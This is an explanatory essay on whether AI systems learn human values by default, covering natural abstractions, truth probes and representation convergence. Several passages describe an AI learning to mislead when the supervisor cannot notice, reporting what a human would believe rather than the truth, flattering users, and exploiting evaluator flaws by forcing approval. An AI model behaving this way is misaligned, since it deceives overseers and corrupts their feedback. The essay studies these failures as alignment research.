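*Alignment By Default* (2020), by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, begins its optimistic argument with systems trained only to predict data. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the facts about its trees, but picking out the trees would be hard. Neural networks make this much easier, since a single neuron or a simple pattern of activity often responds to trees. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a *natural abstraction*, a concept many different learners would form because of how the world is structured. He thinks people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, and gives a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values.

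Suppose developers then use human feedback to train an evaluator that starts from such a network. The feedback is an imperfect stand-in for what people value, but the evaluator can score well by using the concept it already has, which takes less work than modelling the quirks of the feedback. Wentworth points out that this outcome requires feedback good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal how it was produced, and that there may be no noise level that meets both conditions.

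The range of label counts over which kindness gives the shortest description depends on how many bits each concept takes to state and how well it predicts the labels. Suppose warmth takes 10 bits to state, kindness takes 30 because the learner has read widely, and a full model of the raters takes 300. Suppose also that warmth predicts 90% of the labels, kindness predicts 95%, and the model of the raters predicts all of them. The total description includes the concept and the corrections for labels it gets wrong. Warmth gives the shortest total up to about 110 labels, kindness from about 110 to 940, and the model of the raters after that. If kindness predicted 99% of the labels, it would give the shortest total from about 50 labels to about 3,300.

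Only predictable mistakes give a model of the raters an advantage over kindness, because it can't anticipate random ones either. But preference datasets are large, so even a low rate of predictable mistakes adds up. With 100,000 labels and predictable mistakes in 5% of them, kindness gives the shorter overall description of the labels only if the model of the raters takes over about 28,600 more bits to specify than kindness does. A base model might need far fewer extra bits, since its pretraining consisted largely of predicting what people would write.

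Even if the simple representation exists, Wentworth gives only a 10–20% chance that the trained system ends up aligned with human values in this way, and about a 10% chance that the whole path works. His main worry is that developers will try many systems and keep those that seem to behave well, which selects for systems that look aligned, whether or not they are.

### Correcting the raters' mistakes

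Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) offer a related conjecture in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. If a language model already represents the intended concept well, the simplest fit to flawed feedback may be the intended behaviour, so training would correct some of the feedback's errors. Their main evidence is an earlier study in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels and avoided some of the weaker models' mistakes without being given the correct answers. The strong models got more answers right if they had first trained on unlabelled material related to the task, which presumably made the right concept easier to use.

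But the strong models also copied some of the mistakes. Harris and colleagues expect this when a simple rule, such as "agree with the user", explains many errors. To remedy this, they describe the evaluator in each training prompt, then a better evaluator when people use the model.

In one test, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the imaginary evaluator was. If those values were evenly spread, flattery and honesty earned the same on average when the user was wrong. Models that never saw the evaluator's suggestibility accepted wrong answers 48% of the time. Models that saw it in training and were then told the evaluator was not suggestible at all accepted them 22% of the time.

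That average covers nine training runs, of which six learned to use the description and three stayed sycophantic. The descriptions also gave the models information that ordinary preference labels lack. The experiment therefore supports telling a learner how its labels go wrong, but it provides little evidence about whether simplicity alone would correct those errors.

### "Don't get caught"

Byrnes doubts that the intended value is simpler than its correlates. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a 2025 post that responds to Wentworth among others, he gives the example of two rules that an AI could learn from a supervisor's reactions.

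| The AI's answer | Supervisor's reaction | Verdict of "don't be misleading" | Verdict of "don't get caught being misleading" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Pleased | Good | Good |
| Misleading, and the supervisor notices | Annoyed | Bad | Bad |
| Misleading, and the supervisor doesn't notice | Pleased | Bad | Good |

If training includes only the first two kinds of answer, both rules fit, and the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. If training also includes the third kind, the labels favour the second rule, and collecting more of them makes the problem worse.

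Byrnes argues that neither rule is clearly simpler, because both require a model of what the supervisor believes. He expects the AI to learn the second rule first, because it is directly connected to the supervisor's annoyance, which the AI can observe. In Wentworth's picture, the learner finds the good concept early and might later overfit. On Byrnes's account, the learner adopts the bad concept from the start, so stopping training early or penalising complexity wouldn't help.

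No experiment has tested these two rules directly, but Byrnes's expectation fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks favour easily extracted features, even over somewhat more reliable ones. One objection is that the second rule also requires predicting what the supervisor will notice, which could be difficult when the deception is elaborate.

People face similar incentives, yet most don't learn to betray absent friends whenever they can get away with it. Byrnes tentatively suggests that the brain updates its model of compassion only when the senses detect another person. The model stays active at other times, so thinking about a distant person's suffering still hurts, but getting away with a betrayal doesn't retrain the model. Standard reward training doesn't pause updates in this way.

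### Translating or simulating

The Alignment Research Center studied the same choice for truthful answers in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and its reporter answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to know the answer.

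Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ if a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a fake image of it. If the people who label the training scenes make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better.

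Whether the translator is simpler than the simulator may depend on how capable the predictor is. The simulator needs a model of human reasoning, which does not grow with the predictor. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, but that dictionary may grow. Suppose the model of human reasoning takes a million bits. The translator is simpler if the dictionary for a modest predictor takes 10,000 bits, but the simulator is simpler if a much more capable predictor uses unfamiliar concepts and its dictionary takes 10 million. A preference for short rules could therefore produce honesty in weak systems but not in strong ones.

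Christiano and colleagues think penalising computation is more promising. The translator can reuse the predictor's calculations, whereas the simulator has to work through each scene again as a human would. The penalty fails if simulating human reasoning takes little computation on the training questions. They also consider penalising reporters that depend on the end of the predictor's calculation, since the predictor should compute whether a theft happens before it computes what the camera will show. Their counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft happens.

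Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more or depend more on the predictor's internal state. A simulator could earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that a person would find believable.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can find any plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore show that simplicity doesn't guarantee honesty. Finding out how often real networks would learn to simulate a human requires experiments.

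### Concepts that rest on a mistake

Some values may be simple for people only because they misunderstand the world. Byrnes applies this idea to manipulation, empowerment and *corrigibility* (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026).

According to Byrnes, people intuitively treat a person's will as a cause that has no causes of its own. This makes manipulation easy to recognise. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the action seems to come from Bob's will, so Bob has manipulated Ahmed. But everyone's wants have causes, including hunger, upbringing and conversations with other people. The better a learner can predict someone, the harder it is to say which of that person's choices are their own. Byrnes expects a very capable AI to form concepts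 that match the world closely, so a value attached to "manipulation" could lose its meaning as the AI learns.

The intuitive distinction between good advice and manipulation is hard to replace with a precise rule. A rule against changing what people want would also forbid telling them important facts. An AI forbidden to care what people end up believing would be a poor teacher, because a good teacher notices confusion and works to remove it. Byrnes reviews several such proposals and finds none that separates advice from manipulation.

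His argument concerns a future brain-like AI, and he declines to say whether it applies to language models. The human concept of manipulation stays useful for predicting human writing, however well a model understands the brain, because people will go on using the word. But "what people would call manipulation" is close to what a human simulator reports, so an AI that valued avoiding it might still try to influence people in ways they wouldn't recognise.

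### What do truth probes track?

Truth is the best value for testing this dispute because researchers can check the answers. They usually run the test with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. A probe trained on easy statements could learn to detect truth, what the labeller believes, or something else that matches both. Most of these studies score a probe by how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

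Early results were encouraging. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when it was "Bob". In one task, Bob accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. On Alice's questions, the right answer and the answer the model was about to give were the same, so a probe trained on them could have learned either. When the researchers tested the probes on Bob's questions, where the two differed, the best method closed 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When they trained it on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it closed 75%, which corresponds to a score of about 0.79.

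These probes followed something other than the model's output. But Alice was always right, so the test could not separate the truth from what Alice would say. When the name changed to Alice, probes trained on Bob's wrong labels didn't follow the model's output either. This suggests that the models represented both Bob's answers and the correct ones, and that a probe picks up whichever its training labels match.

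*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds evidence that networks represent truth and belief separately. The direction of a probe for what people of a past era believed was almost unrelated to that of a probe for truth. According to the paper, however, the truth probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

Other recent work has found many cases where truth probes fail. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes from a well-known 2023 study by comparing them with classifiers given only the wording of each statement. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were 97% accurate on Spanish translations, while the wording-only classifiers were 49% accurate. But when the probes were trained only on "larger than" statements and tested only on "smaller than" statements, the probe for a 13-billion-parameter model was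 only 7% accurate. It had probably learned whether the larger number came first, which makes a "larger than" statement true but a "smaller than" statement false. The probe for a 70-billion-parameter model was 55% accurate.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found a similar reversal inside a single model. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In the model's early layers, these probes got nearly every negated statement backwards, while in the middle layers they handled negation well. They still failed when the model had to count how many of five cities were in a given country. Training on a two-city version didn't help much, and the resulting probe scored 0.57 on five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the model did contain the information, but the probe hadn't learned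 to use it from the easier examples.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, analysed over 2,000 probes and found that true and false statements also became harder to separate as their wording became less like the models' pretraining data. Some failures may depend more on the model than on the probe, as Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed for negation in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. But a larger model is not always enough, since the probe for the 70-billion-parameter model was only 55% accurate on the "smaller than" statements.

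*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests truth against expectation most directly. Its probes transferred well between definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The researchers then asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user now expected false statements, they counted true ones as lies. On that scoring, a probe for objective truth should score near 0 and a probe for what the user expects should score near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they followed neither consistently.

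They did no better at detecting flattery, where a model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. This was partly due to chat training. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on four other kinds of truth scored 0.74 at detecting flattery before chat training and 0.62 after it.

A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each kind. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence for a general truth direction that narrower training fails to find. But the data included the statements with reversed scoring, so the probe can't be tracking objective truth alone. It may track something closer to whether a statement is honest in its context.

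The evidence does not fully support either side. Wentworth's premise that networks learn useful concepts is fairly well supported, since they clearly represent a lot about truth. The second step, in which a few simple labels pick out the right concept, often fails. But the probes that failed rarely tracked "what the labeller would say", and more often tracked sentence structure, familiarity or the subject of the examples. A network trained to be honest might also generalise differently from a linear probe, which can only read what another network has already computed.

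### Noses, boredom and the highest score

Another optimistic argument is that enough examples could teach a network human values even if those values aren't simple. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that value is fragile because an AI that had learned every human value except boredom might fill the future with one pleasant moment, repeated forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet networks trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose. Leaving out a whole feature is the kind of mistake a child makes when drawing from memory, or a person makes when listing human values.

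Grace adds that people's values differ, so an AI's values need not match anyone's exactly. She finds it hard to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, though she accepts that an AI which only pretended to share human values would be an exception. The difference between Byrnes's two rules could be another, since they agree on everything the supervisor can see and may differ enormously elsewhere.

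The analogy is also weak because a face generator has to produce typical faces, while an AI that plans has to rank possible actions and choose the one that scores highest. An evaluator can be accurate on typical cases and still fail on the cases it ranks first.

Suppose an evaluator scores almost every plan correctly, but one plan in a million exploits a flaw and gets a huge score despite being terrible. A test on 1,000 random plans would almost certainly find nothing wrong. If an AI instead searches through random plans for the best score, its risk of choosing a flawed one rises quickly:

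| Plans searched | Chance that the highest-scoring plan is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

The evaluator is equally accurate in every row. The search finds its errors because the errors have high scores.

How much harm this does depends on how large the rare errors are. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. A plan's expected true value is then half its score. The highest-scoring plan will probably fall short of its score, but it still has the highest expected true value. The danger comes from errors that can grow much larger than any real difference in value, as when an AI rewarded for human approval finds a way to force people to approve.

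Image classifiers show the same effect. Byrnes notes that the images that maximise a classifier's output are trippy patterns, even if the classifier recognises ordinary photographs well. Grace's argument therefore rebuts the fear that a network will omit boredom, but it doesn't show that small errors stay harmless when an AI searches for the highest score.

A defender of the argument could reply that an AI doesn't need to search so hard. It could generate plans that resemble familiar ones and choose the best of 100, which in the example carries a risk of only 0.01%. Penalties that keep a chatbot close to its starting model work similarly. But the AI would then rarely find very unusual plans, and some of the things people most want from advanced AI, such as new cures, may require them. Better evaluators would also help. If only one plan in a billion were flawed, searching 10 million plans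 would carry a 1% risk, but searching a billion would bring the risk back to 63%.

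## Do people and machines form the same abstractions?

Wentworth's argument for optimism depends on whether neural networks divide up the world as people do. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* says that they largely will. It claims that the physical world can be summarized briefly and well, because most details of an object don't affect things far away. It also claims that these summaries match many ordinary human concepts, and that a wide range of learners, including neural networks, will settle on the same ones. For example, an astronomer predicting a planet's orbit can ignore nearly everything about its star except mass and position. Any other learner with the same task has reason to keep the same few numbers.

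### Two batches of coin flips

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell work out when one learner's concept must carry over to another. They treat a concept as a *latent*, a quantity a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe.

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 70% of the time and one that lands heads 30% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it in two equal batches, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The learner sees only the flips, and its latent, $\Lambda$, is which coin it was. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

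$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \approx H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \approx 0.$$

The condition on the left, *mediation*, requires the parts to be independent given the latent. The two batches meet it exactly, because someone who knows which coin it is can't predict the second batch any better after seeing the first. The condition on the right, *redundancy*, requires each part alone to be nearly enough to identify the latent, where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Whether the batches meet this condition depends on their size.

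| Flips in each batch | Uncertainty about the coin after seeing one batch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0.88 bits |
| 10 | 0.32 bits |
| 100 | less than 0.0001 bits |

Wentworth and Lorell use a harder example, in which the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1 and each of two batches has 1,000 flips. Neither batch reveals the exact bias, but someone who has seen one can nearly always tell which side came up more often in the other. Their remaining uncertainty about this averages only about 0.06 bits, and nearly all of it comes from coins close to fair.

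The theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the flips. Each has a latent that makes the batches independent, but the two latents may be very different. Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, Alice can work out her latent from either batch and get the same answer. Given Bob's latent, the batches are independent, so her two answers are too. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so fixing the value of Bob's latent also fixes the value of Alice's.

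For the other direction, Bob could choose the whole first batch or the whole second batch as his latent, since either trivially makes the batches independent. For Alice's latent to follow from both choices, each batch must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. When Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent determines the other. The results also hold when the conditions have small errors, but with correspondingly weaker guarantees.

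### What the theorem leaves open

Many situations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines. Temperature in a gas at equilibrium comes close, because a thermometer gives about the same reading in every region and the regions are nearly independent once the temperature is known. For justice, it is much less clear what the parts would be. If they were several witnesses' accounts of a quarrel, each account alone would have to settle whether the outcome was just.

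The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Bob has Alice's concept. If Bob's latent is a record of every flip, it determines which coin was flipped, but Bob may never have worked that out. The theorem doesn't limit how complicated the translation between their latents can be, so Christiano and colleagues' worry about an ever-growing dictionary between an AI's concepts and human ones remains. An evaluator that assigned value to Bob's latents might find no simple feature in them that corresponds to Alice's concept.

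Alice and Bob must also agree in their predictions. In scenes where kindness and smiles always occur together, each can be inferred from the other, and the natural latent is whatever they have in common. Two learners could agree completely about that latent and still disagree about a kind act without a smile. They could also share a concept but value it differently, as a con artist and a victim may do with trust.

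Wentworth and Lorell also hoped to extend the result to a looser kind of latent, which only requires each part to be as informative about the latent as all the parts together. They announced a proof that whenever such a latent exists, a natural latent of the stricter kind exists too. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof and listed the problem as open.

### From pictures to captions

Whether real learners converge on the same abstractions is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. They also cite evidence that neural networks converge with one another, including *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are approaching a shared statistical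 model of reality.

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its *representation*, and two inputs are similar for the network if their lists are close. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture they found the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model, and for its caption the ten nearest captions according to the language model. The score is the average share of these neighbours that match. Better language models tended to score higher, although they had never processed a picture.

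The highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that fewer than two in ten neighbours matched. Unrelated models would score about 0.01, so the agreement is far above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

They also offer a theoretical reason to expect convergence. One common kind of training teaches a network which things tend to occur together. In the ideal case, the similarity it learns between $a$ and $b$ is, apart from a constant,

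$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ each occur in 10% of scenes, they would occur together in 1% of scenes by chance. If they occur together in 5%, the ratio is 5 and the similarity is positive. If each event had exactly one picture and one description, events would occur together equally often in pictures and in text, so an ideal learner trained on pictures and one trained on text would arrive at the same similarities. Huh and colleagues tested this idea with colours and found that similarities learned from text and from photographs both resembled the way people perceive colours.

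Real pictures and descriptions are not paired so neatly, and each leaves things out. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", an idea that is easy to write but hard to photograph. Abstract concepts matter most for values, and Huh and colleagues accept that such concepts will require a more nuanced version of the hypothesis.

### Plato against Aristotle

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models can look more alike even when they aren't. First, larger models represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises some similarity scores when the set of test inputs is limited, even for unrelated representations. Second, larger models have more layers. Researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, so more layers mean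 more chances of a high score by luck.

The remedy is to shuffle the captions repeatedly, so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and recalculate the final score each time. The researchers then find a threshold $\tau$ that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, and rescale the real score:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.4 on a scale that ends at 1 becomes 0.14 if the threshold is 0.3, and 0 if the threshold is 0.4 or more.

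Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the language model's ability and the pair's similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a standard global measure, which uses the whole pattern of distances, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap between nearest neighbours. They say the global trend largely disappeared, although 0.45 is still a moderate correlation. Their alternative, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, is that networks increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart things are.

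The agreement about neighbours may be rather coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection used to find each item's neighbours. The agreement score between a vision model and a language model, based on their ten nearest neighbours, fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest match can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in large collections, so size alone doesn't explain the drop.

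When Koepke and colleagues used the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, so that the number of neighbours grew with the collection, the agreement between pictures and text stayed stable. The models therefore shared broad categories but arranged the items within them differently. Longer captions increased the agreement only up to about 100–250 words. The most recent language models agreed with vision models less than expected from the 2024 trend, given the language models' scores on reasoning and knowledge tests.

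In an October 2026 reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues argue that these studies reach different conclusions partly because some test for stronger agreement than others. For example, two models can rank all distances in the same order but disagree about their sizes. They also show that the calibration can remove a real trend. Chance raises the best match among many layers more in some models than in others, and correcting for this can lower the models' scores too much. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned a rising trend with size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best pair, the correction did not reverse the trend. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

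Despite all of this, people and networks still agree on broad categories, but the cases where candidate concepts give different answers often depend on finer distinctions. A network could group friendly and hostile remarks much as people do and still classify a blunt but kind remark as hostile.

### Sharks, dolphins and shared data

According to the *convergent abstraction hypothesis*, a more modest rival that appeared in 2026, learners form similar concepts when they have similar data, similar tasks and similar pressure to compress what they learn. In the same way, sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both have to swim fast, although their ancestors looked very different. Learners' concepts may stop being similar when any of their conditions changes, just as squid, which also swim fast but have no backbone, evolved a very different body.

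Both hypotheses predict that today's networks will agree to some extent, but their predictions differ for learners with different senses, goals or training. Such learners should still find a concept that is natural in Wentworth's sense, but they could fail to find one that is merely convergent.

The comparisons of pictures and captions can't settle whether people and machines form the same abstractions, because people took the photographs, chose which to publish and wrote the text. Koepke and colleagues describe the agreement on broad categories as "expected from overlapping internet data". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, adds that some of the apparent alignment may reflect chance correlations instead of a shared reality. Adding medical scans and satellite images would make the data more varied, but people also designed the scanners and satellites and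 decided where to point them.

Shared human choices alone don't explain why colours that look alike also occur in similar contexts, since photographs and sentences record the world in very different ways. The structure of the world and the choices of the people who recorded it probably both contribute. A stronger test would compare networks trained on recordings that nobody had selected or described.

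For someone building an evaluator today, the weaker hypothesis may be enough, since developers train their models on human data. But the agreement between people and models can be fragile in ways that ordinary cases don't reveal. An image classifier that agrees with people about almost every ordinary photograph of an apple can still mistake an apple for a toaster when the photograph is changed too faintly for people to notice. Reinforcement learning also changes what a model is optimized for, so a concept that resembled the human one after pretraining might become less like it.

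### Animals, equality and rest

Concepts also have levels of abstraction, such as dalmatian, dog and animal. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations Across Abstraction Levels* (Nature, 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found that vision models do not capture all of these levels as people do. The researchers trained a model to imitate people's judgements of which things are similar, then used it to teach other vision models the same similarity structure. The retrained models matched human judgements better at several levels and coped better with unfamiliar kinds of images.

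That result suggests that the mismatch comes partly from training and that developers can reduce it. But they can do so only where they have human judgements for the model to imitate, and even the broadest categories in such studies cover only visible things.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, studied more abstract concepts in six open-weight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They chose ten values, including equality, patriotism, curiosity and rest. For each value, they trained a probe on 720 short passages, half about the value and half about something else. The probe learned to predict the scores OpenAI's GPT-4o gave each word for its relevance to the value.

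They then applied the probes to accounts of concrete events. One account, which never uses the word "curiosity", describes children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. Each probe responded more strongly to events that illustrated its value than to events that illustrated other values, and the same was true of written reasoning about decisions. A probe that had learned only to detect the word "curiosity" could not have done this.

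The researchers also added a probe's direction to a model's internal activity while the model read. This changed how often the model judged an event relevant to the value and which of two actions it chose. It had no clear effect on judgements of abstract passages, perhaps because the model was already nearly certain about those.

So these models have representations that connect an abstract value to concrete cases and can influence decisions. The results don't show whether the values are the same as people's, because GPT-4o supplied the labels. Zhang and colleagues found that the probes agreed well with three other AI models' ratings of the events, but this still compares models with models. The ten values also differ so much that a rough representation of each is enough to tell "equality" from "rest", and a probe could pass while tracking "politics" instead of equality. A harder test would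 ask people to label events that are equal but unfair, or fair but unequal.

### Do people agree with one another?

Machines can't match a single set of human concepts if people's own concepts differ. Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, compared how 20 adults understood 90 words, using ratings of how the words' meanings were related and the patterns of brain activity the words evoked. On both measures, people differed more over abstract words than over concrete ones. The researchers link this to experience. Concrete words are tied to sensory experience, and people can point at the same object to check that they mean the same thing. Abstract words depend more on language for their meaning, and people have heard them used in different ways.

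Even concrete words vary in meaning from person to person. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked people to judge similarities and features for animals and politicians. They estimated that each common noun has at least ten to thirty distinguishable variants of its meaning in the population. If ten variants were equally common, two random people would share one only 10% of the time. Participants greatly overestimated how many others shared their concept.

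People can still communicate despite these differences. Two people whose concepts of a penguin differ will still agree about nearly every penguin they see. Differences are more likely to matter for words like "fair", because disputes about fairness tend to concern borderline cases.

One person's concept can also change within an hour. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots, from very blue to very purple, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. Judgments of threatening faces shifted in the same way, and as clearly unethical research proposals became rarer, people began to reject proposals they would have accepted earlier. Warning people about the effect or paying them to stay consistent did not eliminate it.

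This complicates the idea that a network could match a fixed human concept. Raters who check a chatbot's answers for harm might widen their concept of harm as the chatbot improves, so the same answer could get a different label a year later. Some widening may be reasonable, since people sometimes raise their standards on purpose once the worst abuses are gone. But people who judged the dots also widened their concept of blue, where they had no reason to change their standard.

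### Human-like similarity and human values

If a learner's concepts resemble a person's, the person's values should be easier for it to learn. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. Their agent extrapolates from actions it has tried to similar ones. In the simplest case, with one known action, it predicts the value of a new action by multiplying the known value by the similarity between the two. Suppose the agent learns that stealing sweets scores 40 points below neutral. If it treats stealing a coin as 0.9 similar, it predicts a score of 36 below neutral, but if it treats the two as only 0.1 similar, it predicts 4 below. The label is the same in both cases, so the predictions differ only because of the representation.

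The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. People rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, fairness, honesty and difficulty. Other people rated how similar pairs of actions were. The agent spent 1,000 steps trying 25 of the actions and learning from the average human ratings. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

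In most runs, the agent's similarities came from one of about 20 language models. None matched people closely, with correlations with human similarity judgements ranging from 0.06 to 0.40, the highest being GPT-4's. For nine of the ten qualities, agents with more human-like similarities scored higher on the new actions, with correlations from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.63 for morality.

A correlation across models could arise because more human-like models are also better in other ways. To address this, Wynn and colleagues also blended increasing proportions of the human similarities into each model's own. Every model performed better as the human share rose, which is better evidence that the similarities themselves made the difference.

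As a control, they gave the agent an arbitrary goal, the number of characters in each description. They compared human similarity judgments with similarities based only on this number. The table gives the average score per step for this goal and for three of the human values.

| What the agent had to learn | Human similarities, while learning | Length similarities, while learning | Human similarities, new actions | Length similarities, new actions |
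|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80.0 | 44.1 | 71.3 | 51.6 |
| Fairness | 94.4 | 45.7 | 85.4 | 51.1 |
| Honesty | 81.3 | 45.1 | 71.9 | 47.9 |
| Length of description | 70.2 | 80.4 | 48.3 | 44.3 |

Agents learned the values much better with human similarities than with length similarities, but learned length worse. While learning morality, the agent with human similarities took about 38 immoral actions in 1,000 steps, and the agent with length similarities took 594. The control result was weaker on new actions, where human similarities did slightly better even for length. The researchers attribute this to a few unlucky splits of the 50 actions, and say that length similarities usually did at least about as well.

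Part of the advantage may come from the human similarity ratings already containing some of the moral judgement that the agent is supposed to learn. People probably judge stealing a coin and cheating a taxi driver to be similar partly because both are wrong. This doesn't make the ratings less useful, but the experiment can't show that a morally neutral picture of the world would help as much.

Difficulty was the only one of the ten qualities for which more human-like similarities did not reliably help the agent predict people's ratings of new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends on a person's abilities, so an average across people doesn't describe any individual very well. The same could be true of contested moral questions, which this experiment mostly avoided. Its raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and averaging 20 ratings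 for each action removed their disagreements from the agent's training data.

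## Would shared abstractions make the extrapolation of values predictable?

Suppose an AI system ends up with the same concept of human flourishing as people have. That alone would not be enough to predict which futures it would favour. *Value extrapolation* means extending a value learned in familiar cases to cases where its usual features come apart. It goes as people intend only if four things are true:

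1. The learner has the intended concept.
2. The evaluator attaches value to that concept and not to a correlate.
3. The concept still applies in the new case.
4. The concept's features have the weights that people would give them.

Research on shared abstractions mostly concerns whether the learner has the concept. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) uses a simulation to show how a mismatch in concepts can lead a learner to infer the wrong preference. The learner watched a demonstrator who could go to a pink goal or a yellow one. The demonstrator preferred pink, but reaching it required using notches, which the demonstrator did not understand, and only one of three demonstrations ended there. A learner that ignored this gap in the demonstrator's concepts confidently concluded that the demonstrator preferred yellow. Another learner, which also considered which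 concepts the demonstrator had, correctly inferred the preference for pink from the same demonstrations.

A network can represent a concept without an evaluator learning to track it. Some of the truth probes, for example, tracked sentence structure in networks that also represented truth. Even an evaluator that tracks the right concept can misjudge a new case, because the concept no longer applies or because its features support different judgments.

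### One concept, two sets of weights

Suppose flourishing consists of happiness, achievement and freedom, each scored from −1 to 1. Evaluator A weights them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and evaluator B weights them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Life | Happiness | Achievement | Freedom | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good in every way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rather bad in every way | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
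| Slightly happier than it is free | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Happy but unfree | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

As with accuracy and length, only the sum of the weights matters while the features move together, and both sets add up to 1. A scores the happy but unfree life at 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and B scores it at 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A would bring such lives about and B would prevent them, even though their concepts of flourishing have the same three features.

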